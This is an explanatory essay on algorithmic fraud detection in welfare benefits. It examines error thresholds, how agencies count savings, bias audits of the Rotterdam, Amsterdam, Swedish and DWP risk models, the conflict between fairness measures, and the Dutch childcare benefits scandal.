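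Nobody complains about missed fraud, but the Department for Work and Pensions looks for it every year. By 2025 the public auditor had qualified its opinion on the department's accounts for 37 years in a row because of fraud and error. These qualified opinions put steady pressure on officials to find overpayments.

### Ten guilty persons and one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer", as quoted in *Error Aversions and Due Process*. If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold for conviction is a 10/11 probability of guilt, or about 0.91. Few people take the ratio literally. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* treats it as a slogan for the broader idea that false acquittals are preferable to false convictions.

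*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that even the broader idea lacks a good modern justification. The idea became prominent when death was the only penalty for many crimes. Its usual defence, that false convictions do more harm than false acquittals, is based on individual cases and leaves out effects on the whole system. The article suggests that the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and might even leave them worse off, though it admits that the size of these effects is uncertain.

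Similarly, a benefits agency that may never stop a payment without near certainty could respond by demanding more paperwork from everyone, including honest claimants, before it pays anything. This is a good argument against applying a threshold of 0.91 to every action, but a weaker one for suspending people on thin evidence, because the agency could ask questions first.

*The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) objects to the ratio itself. It proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted. For Child Benefit, the second risk is small for any one person because the whole public shares the loss. Fraud and error cost about £270 million a year, or roughly £39 for each family that receives the benefit. A family with one child loses more than that in a fortnight if its payments are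 wrongly suspended. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, since small losses to millions of people add up, but it shows why a total in pounds is a poor measure of harm.

Many people reject Blackstone's view altogether. Bastian's *Aversion to Error* describes research finding that Americans regard wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions as equally serious. *Error Aversions and Due Process* recounts a Texas case in which the judge let a lawyer ask prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's ratio. The appeal court noted that jurors might disagree because they thought no error acceptable or because they disliked the particular numbers. But even people who weigh the two errors equally should want a threshold of 0.5, and the average flag in the first example falls well below that.

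A short suspension is much less serious than a prison sentence, and an agency can reverse it, so a lower ratio than Blackstone's may be reasonable. But a criminal court convicts people only after a trial, while a benefit claimant may get no hearing before the money stops.

### The case against leniency

Missed fraud has victims too. The Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025–26 and estimates that it lost £8.6 billion of this after recoveries. That money could have paid for higher benefits or other services. Undetected honest mistakes can also hurt the people who make them, because a small weekly overpayment can grow into a debt they struggle to repay.

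Criminals sometimes use innocent people's records to steal from the state. Dunton (2026), in *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, reports that criminals used one phishing attack on about 100,000 taxpayers' accounts to claim false tax repayments, at a cost of £56.7 million. Delaying a freeze during such an attack would not help the account's owner.

Relaxing controls can also be expensive. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department suspended some checks on Universal Credit to pay a surge of new claimants quickly. In 2021–22, 12.5% of its reviews found someone who was not eligible, compared with 7.0% in 2025–26. The missing checks probably contributed to the difference, but they can't explain all of it, because the pandemic also changed much else about who claimed and why. Widespread fraud may also make voters less willing to pay for benefits, which would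 eventually hurt honest claimants, though this effect is very hard to estimate in pounds.

The weight given to a wrongful flag relative to a missed fraud is therefore a political choice. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses the philosophers' term "inductive risk" for the chance of error that a decision-maker accepts by acting on a probability, and describes setting its level as an ethical decision. Statisticians can work out how many people each threshold would harm, but they have no special authority to decide how many are too many.

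Ministers and senior officials have the authority to decide how much risk to accept, but they may never be asked to. HMRC's internal auditors found that staff had changed its travel check without properly considering how much risk the organisation was willing to accept. The National Audit Office has recommended that HMRC state that level of risk in future, so that staff can apply it consistently.

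### What agencies count as savings

An agency can estimate the base rate by checking a random sample of claims, and precision by investigating every flagged claim. The detection rate is harder to estimate because it also requires checking claims the software did not flag. In the first example, 4,000 frauds remain among 935,000 unflagged claims. A random check of 1,000 of those claims would find about four frauds, far too few for a reliable estimate.

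A fair test of targeting compares the targeted group with a random group reviewed under the same rules. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions found errors in 20% of the Universal Credit claims it picked for targeted review and in 24% of the random sample for its annual statistics. The department said that comparing the two rates is unfair because the random exercise counts errors as small as 10p, while targeted reviews look for larger sums. According to the National Audit Office, the department concluded from its own analysis that targeting found more error, by about 12 percentage points.

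Investigators' conclusions are not always reliable either. Robodebt's apparent success rate included people who had merely failed to disprove a debt. HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, and Dunton reports that in January 2026 it deemed some 5,600 of them to have left the country. Not replying is some evidence that a claimant has emigrated, since emigrants may never see the letter, but letters can also go to an old address, as some of Robodebt's did. The number of people found ineligible fell from 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as claimants asked for reconsideration, according to HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026).

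HMRC holds no breakdown of how many of the rest involved fraud and how many involved error, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026), a record of ministers' answers.

The savings that agencies report depend on further assumptions. The Department for Work and Pensions claims to have saved £4.5 billion through counter-fraud work between April 2022 and March 2025. It adds the past overpayments it found, less an allowance for money it will never recover, to the future overpayments it believes it prevented. For the future overpayments, it has to guess how long each would have lasted. Stopping an overpayment of £50 a week saves £2,600 if it would have continued for a year, and twice that if for two years.

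The department revised these assumptions in 2023–24, so each overpayment detected from 2024–25 onwards adds more to its reported savings than before. Those savings rose from £1.35 billion in 2023–24 to £2.0 billion in 2024–25, and some of the rise may come from the new method.

The department also estimates an indirect effect of its investigations, which includes people it suspects closed their claims because it had started investigating them. Many may have been fraudsters who expected to be caught, and ending their claims saves real money. Others may have been entitled to the money but unable to find the right documents, or frightened by the accusation. Their benefit also stops, and the department cannot tell the two groups apart without further enquiry.

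When an entitled person gives up, the "saving" is money that the government owed and did not pay, so it should be counted as part of C_FP. Counting it as a success makes a wrongful flag look profitable, which gives an agency that judges its checks by total savings a reason to lower the threshold and make its forms harder to complete. The agency could correct for this by tracing a random sample of people who closed their claims or never replied, and finding out whether they had been entitled. If 100 out of 500 had been, the agency should subtract their share from its savings, record it as harm and offer to restart their payments.

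## Scoring people for fraud risk: what audits of welfare models found

Even a well-chosen threshold does little good if the risk score is poor. Agencies usually build these scores from their own past investigations, which provide little information about the people they never investigated.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model it had built with Accenture, a consultancy, to choose some of the welfare recipients it investigated. About 30,000 people in the city receive welfare. Rotterdam disclosed its method in unusual detail, giving the model and its source code to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked on the story with the magazine WIRED. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the model worked and how they tested it.

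### How a model learns from past investigations

Rotterdam built its fraud model using data on people it had already investigated. For each person, it had 315 pieces of information and a verdict of fraud or no fraud. The information included age, gender, neighbourhood, languages, relationships and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. Software then built 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions (such as whether the person is a woman) that ends in a number. Each new tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. Together the trees gave everyone on welfare a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest scorers each year.

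The software could learn only from cases with a verdict, and the city had chosen those cases unevenly. Some were drawn at random, while others came from anonymous tips or from "theme" investigations of a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations do, and more of the tips concern women, the model will link being a woman with fraud even if women and men cheat equally often. If the city then investigates more women, it will find more fraud among them, and the next year's training data will seem to confirm the link.

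Some groups hardly appeared in the training data. People under 27 made up about 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients but only 0.4% of the training data (52 people). Yet age had nearly three times as much influence on the score as any other input, and younger people got higher scores.

Data from past investigations also overstates how common fraud is, because agencies mostly investigate people they already suspect. About half the people in Rotterdam's training data had a fraud verdict, compared with about 21% of those the city investigated at random. A model trained on the first group gives scores that are too high for the general population. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a real probability of only about 0.52. This mattered less in Rotterdam, which ranked people by score and selected those at the top, but an agency that acts on everyone above a fixed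 score will flag far too many people.

The verdicts are also weak evidence of dishonesty. Rotterdam was looking for "illegalities", which included failing to report a change in one's household or finances, something people can do by mistake. According to Lighthouse Reports, caseworkers at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency checked a random sample of applications for a benefit for parents who stay at home with a sick child. They counted the days that the agency had paid incorrectly, but did not establish whether the parents had meant to deceive anyone. To estimate fraud, the agency then classed every application with two or more incorrect days as fraudulent. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications met that threshold, but just over 6% would have met a threshold of four days.

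In 2022, the Swedish agency's investigators looked into 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year, prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Criminal courts need strong proof, so some of the other parents may well have cheated. But the agency had no verdict on intent for most of the cases it called fraud.

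Removing sensitive information from the data does not necessarily make a model neutral, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. About 20 of Rotterdam's inputs concerned language. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights, an official advisory body, has concluded that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. Similarly, the length of someone's last relationship can partly reveal whether they have children.

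An agency can correct some of these problems by investigating a random sample, which gives it verdicts on people nobody suspected and lets it compare base rates between groups. But the same investigators reach the verdicts, so if they are stricter with migrants' paperwork, the random sample will contain that bias too. Small groups are also hard to assess, since a group with 5% of recipients makes up only about 50 people in a sample of 1,000. Random investigations also put people through an inquiry without any reason to suspect them.

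### Higher scores for women, parents and migrants

Lighthouse Reports did not have the verdicts for Rotterdam, so it could not count wrongful flags. Instead, it tested whether changing one characteristic changed the score. For gender, the team made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and changed nothing else. The team, like the city, defined high risk as the top tenth of scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in that range, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch.

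Parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as their numbers would suggest. When the team gave everyone in the data one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the effect came from other characteristics common among parents. Disadvantages could also add up. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man's.

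These comparisons don't prove that the model was wrong about anyone. If one group breaks the rules more often, an accurate model will give it higher scores, and some of the invented profiles may match few real people. Rotterdam's model also predicted fraud poorly, which is stronger evidence against it. The city's evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than random selection. If random selection finds a problem in 21% of cases, that suggests the model finds one in about 32%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data, called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure implies. But even the city's figure is too low to justify intrusive home visits.

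Rotterdam had written code to check whether the model selected too many people of a given age, gender, district or relationship status, but confirmed that it had not used the code. The city changed the model's inputs four times before giving up on it in 2021. According to the WIRED story carried by Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city defended the system's aim by saying that the longer an unreported change goes unnoticed, the worse the result for the person who has to repay the money. That is true, but it supports early checks in general, not this way of choosing whom to check.

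### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

With its Smart Check model, Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 inputs, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background, and a type of algorithm that people can inspect. It sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

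The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also ran tests for Lighthouse Reports and returned the totals, since privacy law prevented it from handing over individual records. Here is how the first version of the model treated Dutch citizens and other applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
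|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate who got a flag (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong (100% minus precision) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. Both conclusions are correct, and better programming would not necessarily have removed the conflict.

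### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 claimants. In the first group, 100 are ineligible (a base rate of 10%), and in the second, 200 are (20%). In each group, a model detects 60% of the ineligible people, and half of its flags are correct.

In the first group, the model correctly flags 60 people. Since half the flags are right, it also wrongly flags 60 of the 900 eligible people, a false positive rate of 6.7%. In the second group, it correctly flags 120 people and so wrongly flags 120 of the 800 eligible people, a rate of 15%. An eligible person in the second group is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, although the model is equally precise for both groups.

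In general, if p is the base rate, PPV the precision (short for positive predictive value), TPR the detection rate (true positive rate) and FPR the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is the number of ineligible people per eligible person. Multiplying it by the detection rate gives the number of correct flags per eligible person, and the middle factor converts that to the number of wrongful flags. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and detection rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags an eligible person or never detects an ineligible one.

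An agency can equalise the false positive rates, but then either precision or the detection rate will differ between the groups. With a more accurate way of scoring the second group, it could lower that group's false positive rate to 6.7% and still detect 60% of its ineligible members. Flags would then be correct 69% of the time in the second group and 50% in the first. Alternatively, it could keep precision at 50% in both groups, but it would then detect only 27% of the ineligible people in the second.

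### The Amsterdam pilot

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations hurt people, so the burden should fall evenly across groups.

To do this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between migrant backgrounds and suspicion. Before the change, applicants with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western nationalities. Afterwards, the two groups' rates were nearly equal. However, the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants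 grew. The change also made things worse for full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the new version on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The city carried out more investigations than before, but they were hardly any more likely to find a problem. It shelved the model that November.

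The model probably flagged too many people because its cut-off of 0.56 was much too low. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher cut-off could have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. A correction that suits one year's applicants may not suit the next year's, and chance can affect the results of a three-month pilot more than those of a full year.

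The caseworkers the model was meant to replace were also biased. Under the old process, women were more likely than men to face a needless investigation, and applicants with non-Dutch nationality appeared less likely to face one than Dutch applicants. Dropping the model left the city with a different bias, which it had measured only because it was trying to build a fair algorithm.

### Sweden's random sample

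Sweden's Social Insurance Agency refused for three years to give Lighthouse Reports data on its models, arguing that disclosure would help fraudsters. The newsroom got a dataset from the agency's official supervisor instead. It covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 into parents who had claimed the benefit for looking after a sick child. The model had chosen 5,082 of these cases and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random, so the newsroom could compare the people the model selected with claimants in general.

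The model selected women about 1.5 times as often as men, people with a foreign background 2.5 times as often as those with a Swedish background, and people without a degree 3.3 times as often as graduates. Among parents who had made no mistake, women were 1.7 times as likely as men to be flagged, and people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely as others. The absolute risk was small for everyone, because the model selected about one in 200 of the 977,730 applicants.

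However, the model was 1.2 times as precise for people with a foreign background as for those with a Swedish one, and 1.08 times as precise for men as for women. An agency that looked only at precision could have concluded that the model treated migrants well.

The agency had a fairness procedure, but Lighthouse Reports could not establish how often the agency had used it. A group failed the first step if its share of the people selected was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. These limits would have allowed the model to select nearly four times as many women as men. A group that failed could still pass a second step based on precision. Every group in the 2017 data passed one step or the other.

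The agency did not dispute the newsroom's analysis but said that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It would not explain why it had then designed a procedure to make selection fair.

Sweden's data protection regulator began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that the regulator closed the case that November because the risk had ended. The agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI law. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences. Unlike information about education or income, this data can help show whether a parent was off work on the days claimed.

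France's national family benefits fund told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its risk model for bias. In October 2024, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

### Which measure should govern

The argument over fairness measures became prominent in 2016, when the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected that measure of bias. Lighthouse Reports observes that governments tend to prefer measures of how reliable a model's predictions are, while civil rights groups tend to prefer measures of who bears the burden.

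The case for equal precision is that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If flags are right 69% of the time in one group and 50% in another, an official who treats them all alike will be too hard on the second group. The cost formula for setting thresholds supports a similar approach. If a wrongful flag does equal harm to everyone, the agency minimises total harm by using the same probability threshold for every group. Groups with a higher base rate will then usually have more wrongful flags.

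But precision leaves out the honest people who were never flagged, so it can't show how likely an honest person is to be flagged. Even if most flags on other women were right, a woman who has filled in every form correctly faces a greater risk of investigation because of what people who resemble her have done, and she can't reduce that risk by behaving better.

Fairness measures necessarily conflict only when base rates really differ between groups. In Sweden, the random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men, so women's higher false positive rate was not mathematically unavoidable. With equal base rates and nearly equal precision, the formula implies that the rate was higher mainly because the model detected a larger share of women's mistakes than of men's. An agency without a random sample cannot tell whether its measures really conflict or its model is just biased.

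Where a flag leads to a home visit or a frozen payment, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because it measures how many of the people who have done nothing wrong are harmed. Precision should still meet a minimum standard, because a model can be equally precise for every group and still be wrong about two-thirds of the people it flags.

### The British model for benefit advances

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to support new claimants until their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms, confirms that the model learned from the outcomes of past requests. If the model rates a request as high-risk, a member of staff decides whether to pay.

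In July 2025, DWP published its own fairness analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. It covers the year to March 2025 and compares how likely the model was to flag requests from different groups, and how likely staff were to refuse the requests it flagged. The department counts a refusal as a correct flag. A figure of 2 means a group's requests were twice as likely as the comparison group's to be flagged, or to be refused once flagged.

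| Group | Comparison group | Flagged | Flag correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model was more than twice as likely to flag non-UK nationals as UK nationals, but its flags were right about equally often for both groups. It must therefore have wrongly flagged legitimate requests from non-UK nationals at more than twice the rate for UK nationals. For people aged 55 to 65, the model raised more flags and was wrong more often.

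The department considers a result good if both figures are above 1 or both are below it. By that test it had no concerns about couples, although a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person. If half the flags on single claimants were right, only 12% of flags on couples would be, and couples would get about one and a half times as many wrongful flags per request as single claimants. The department accepted that the results for nationality and some age groups were unsatisfactory, and promised to retrain the model.

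It also argued that a disparity does not mean any group is more dishonest, because fraudsters lie about their circumstances and may make requests that resemble those of a particular group. This could explain why the model flags a group often, but it is a poor justification for flags that are usually wrong.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, describes its inquiry in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). It closed the case in August 2026 after the Department for Work and Pensions showed it, partly through classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But Rotterdam's experience with language suggests that a model can disadvantage foreigners without using their nationality, and the department's figures show a large gap.

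The department analysed bias for only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because fewer than 70% of the claimants flagged had answered its optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

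The design does have strengths, however. The department mixes some low-risk requests in with the flagged ones and does not tell staff which are which, so it can estimate how much fraud the model misses. A wrongful flag also does fairly little harm to the claimant if staff approve the request, since the median delay was one day. The model's direct benefit is also small. Trendall reports that over three years it led staff to reject about 7,000 requests and saved less than £5 million. The department says its wider controls prevented much more fraud.

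### A new model for choosing reviews

In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing an AI model on a more intrusive task, choosing existing claims for a Targeted Case Review. *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit, describes this as a check on whether someone is getting the right amount of Universal Credit. The department said the model would only help select cases and that staff would make every decision. Researchers warned that it could disadvantage some claimants.

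In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were justified and how the results differed between groups. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no figures. Her answer could be accurate even if a model sends claims to staff for review, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation.

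The department's defence is the same as the Swedish agency's and has the same weakness. Staff may correct a bad selection, but only after the claimant has gone through the review. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a claimant describes the harm done to her by repeated reviews, which the department carried out despite knowing she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Reviews can do this kind of damage however the department chooses them. To find out whether the new model spreads the burden fairly, the department would have to count how many people in each group it reviewed and found to be claiming correctly, then compare the results with those from a group reviewed at random.

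## When a flag carries the penalty: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The British department says that a flag leads only to a review. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (the *toeslagenaffaire*), a flag immediately held up a family's payments. If an official then found even a small mistake, the tax office could reclaim everything the family had received.

### A benefit paid in advance

The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 and put the tax office in charge of it. Parents who work or study can claim it if their child goes to a registered childcare provider. According to Amnesty International, the state covers up to 96% of the bill for families on low incomes and 33.3% for those on high incomes. Parents have to pay the rest, which is called the personal contribution.

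The tax office's benefits division, Toeslagen, pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards. Paying in advance makes sense because few low-paid parents could pay a nursery for a year and wait for a refund. But a pay rise or a change in nursery hours can leave a family in debt even though nobody has done anything wrong, and the debts can be largest for the poorest families.

Suppose a low-income family and a high-income family each have a childcare bill of €15,000 a year. The low-income family gets €14,400 in benefits and pays €600 itself. The high-income family gets about €5,000 and pays about €10,000. If both have to repay the whole year's benefit, the low-income family owes nearly three times as much.

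Paying first and checking later also makes fraud easier. A case summary by the University of Antwerp traces the crackdown to press reports in the early 2010s about people who collected Dutch benefits while living in other EU countries. The affair became known as the Bulgarian fraud because some cases involved Bulgarian families, and it cost the tax office an estimated €10 million. Politicians wanted faster recovery of money and less leniency, and Toeslagen also had a serious backlog of cases.

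### The risk classification model

In April 2013, Toeslagen began using a risk classification model for childcare benefit and rent benefit. A ministerial letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications, describes the model's purpose as protecting applicants from mistakes as well as preventing abuse. Protecting applicants was a sensible aim, because catching an error early in the year prevents a much larger debt by the end of it.

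Like Rotterdam's model, this one was based on past cases, here applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It checked each new application, or change to an existing one, against several dozen indicators. Each indicator that applied added points to the risk score. Part of the model was self-learning, meaning it could adjust its scoring from experience without a programmer writing the change.

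One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected the argument, because applicants' citizenship status affected their scores and how the tax office treated them.

Another indicator was the age of a person's citizen service number. People born in the Netherlands get this number soon after birth and immigrants get it when they register, so an adult with a recent number is probably a migrant. This made the indicator a proxy for origin, much like the language data in Rotterdam. Eerste Kamer (2024), a document from the Dutch senate, reports that a 2022 analysis found the indicator had a discriminatory effect.

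Toeslagen automatically approved applications with low scores. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand, and applicants got no money until that review was finished. The officials could not see why an application had scored highly, or whether the main reason was the applicant's nationality, but they still had to search the file for a problem.

Between 2014 and 2019, officials handled applications from about 79,000 people the model selected, according to another letter in Officiële bekendmakingen. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality made up a larger share of this group than of all applicants. An MP, citing figures that an advisory committee received in 2019, told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that 82.3% of one top-scoring group earned less than €20,000.

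No one can say exactly how much citizenship added to a score, because Toeslagen often changed the indicators and the model weighed them in combination. One indicator could strengthen or weaken the effect of another. The ministry also pointed out that people reached the top group by scoring highly on several indicators, and that most would probably have stayed there if one had been different. But this is a weak defence, because the remaining indicators may be proxies for the one that changed.

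Toeslagen also used the scores for other purposes. Tweede Kamer (2022), a set of ministerial answers, lists their use by fraud teams, in selecting addresses for joint inspections with other agencies, and in inquiries related to terrorist financing. A score that estimated the chance of a mistake on a benefit application could therefore help bring someone under much more serious suspicion.

### From a small mistake to a ruinous debt

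Officials asked parents under investigation for more evidence that they were entitled to the benefit. Parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. Amnesty, citing the National Ombudsman and a parliamentary inquiry, writes that the tax office consistently refused to explain its decisions. A parent who does not know that the problem is an unsigned contract can send in years of bank statements without fixing it.

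Toeslagen also treated the benefit as all or nothing. It could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments because of a missing signature on the childcare contract or a personal contribution that was late or incomplete. If the low-income family in the example paid €550 of its €600 contribution, it would owe €14,400 because of the €50 shortfall.

Withholding payments could even create the fault later used to justify a demand for repayment. A parent whose benefit had stopped had to pay the full cost of childcare herself. If she fell behind on nursery fees, her own contribution might be incomplete.

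Officials could label a parent a fraudster for any error, however minor. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000 in total, the tax office automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking what the parent had intended. It used the €3,000 limit only to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. Poorer families were more likely to exceed that limit because they received more benefit.

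The tax office required parents with the second label to repay the whole sum immediately instead of in instalments. Universiteit Antwerpen puts the average demand at €27,500 to €30,000, sometimes with added late fees. A family that could spare €200 a month would need more than 11 years to save €27,500. Some parents lost their homes or jobs, and others became ill or divorced.

Refusing parents a payment plan was a separate wrong from demanding the money. In a February 2026 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary responsible for the compensation scheme described parents who owed the money in principle but whom the tax office had wrongly denied instalments. These parents suffered unjustified harm even though the flag and the debt were correct.

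The tax office also had a financial reason to be strict, because it had to show that its new methods of detecting fraud, including the model, recovered enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty calls this a "perverse incentive" to seize as much as possible whether or not the accusations were true. In the example, the investigation looked like a success because the office reclaimed €14,400 rather than only the missing €50, which would hardly have covered the cost of an official's work on the case.

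### How much the model caused

The tax office was wrongly accusing parents of fraud years before it had the model, although the scandal has become a standard warning about algorithms. After 2013, many parents also came under suspicion in ways that did not involve the model.

In a group investigation, the tax office could go after all the parents who used a childcare agency it suspected of fraud. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families in one such case. Officials also searched their databases by nationality, which took only a query. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. Even if everyone in the original alert had been guilty, at least 97% of the people investigated had given no reason for suspicion.

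The tax office also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, in which staff recorded people they suspected of fraud, often without telling them. Other parents received repayment demands after a routine year-end check of their accounts. All of them faced the same strict rules, whether or not the model had given them a high score.

Amnesty's report focuses on the model, which it describes as a system that profiled people by race and that neither officials nor parents could understand. Amnesty wants governments to ban the use of self-learning algorithms in decisions that affect people's rights. But the report also calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination.

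Universiteit Antwerpen puts more of the blame on the law. The act on income-related benefits made parents liable for the full amount, and officials read it as barring them from reducing demands that were out of proportion to the mistake. The highest administrative court upheld this reading several times. The university concludes that automating a flawed process only magnifies its flaws.

However, it also states that parents whom the model identified as likely fraudsters lost their benefit without any official assessing them, but the ministry's letters and Amnesty's report both describe a manual review. That review may have been poor, but it means officials as well as software made the decisions that ruined people.

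The summary also describes software that was "extremely accurate at discovering mistakes". Robodebt, by contrast, calculated false debts from averaged income. Some of the applications the Dutch model selected did contain a mistake, and in those cases the model worked as its developers intended. Under the same penalties, a better model would have found more unsigned contracts, and more families would have gone bankrupt.

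If Toeslagen had kept the model but reclaimed only the sums in doubt, migrants and single parents would still have faced more checks and longer delays. That would have been discriminatory, but few of them would have lost their homes. If it had selected people at random and kept the penalties, the investigations would have been spread more evenly, but families would still have been financially ruined over a missing signature. The penalties therefore explain most of the financial ruin, while the model helps explain who suffered it. The model may also have increased the number of victims by directing officials to files likely to contain mistakes.

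The published totals cannot show by how much. The 79,000 people the model selected include applicants for rent benefit, and selection did not always lead to a demand for repayment. The government has recognised 43,753 parents as victims of the scandal, but they include people whom the tax office pursued before the model existed or found through group investigations.

Blaming the law can also excuse those who applied it too easily. In October 2019 the highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law, although parliament had not changed the wording. Officials and judges could have chosen a more lenient reading earlier.

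Toeslagen has used similar technology in a much less harmful way. In 2018 it began developing a model to predict which parents would have trouble repaying money, according to a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen. Those with the highest scores were to get personal guidance. That model could also be biased, but a parent it selected by mistake would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of a frozen payment.

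### The inquiries and the fall of the government

In 2016 and 2017, four official bodies, including the national audit office and the ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. The tax office continued to pursue parents for years afterwards.

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported that the tax office had unlawfully kept data on applicants' dual nationality, used nationality in the risk model, and used it again when looking for organised fraud. It found that the last two practices were also discriminatory. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* quotes the authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, who complained that the tax office had misled the investigators several times and had not always told the truth straight away.

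Toeslagen had stopped using the model in November 2019 and shut it down permanently in July 2020 because it did not meet legal requirements. In November 2021 the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million, according to Nextens. The finance ministry accepted the authority's findings. The ministry did not release the model's documentation until that month, more than eight years after the model came into use, with Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021). Most of the parents had already had to argue their cases without the documentation.

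A parliamentary committee held public hearings in 2020 and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. The committee found that the tax office had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised lawmakers and judges. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. The cabinet admitted that the tax office had been more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality.

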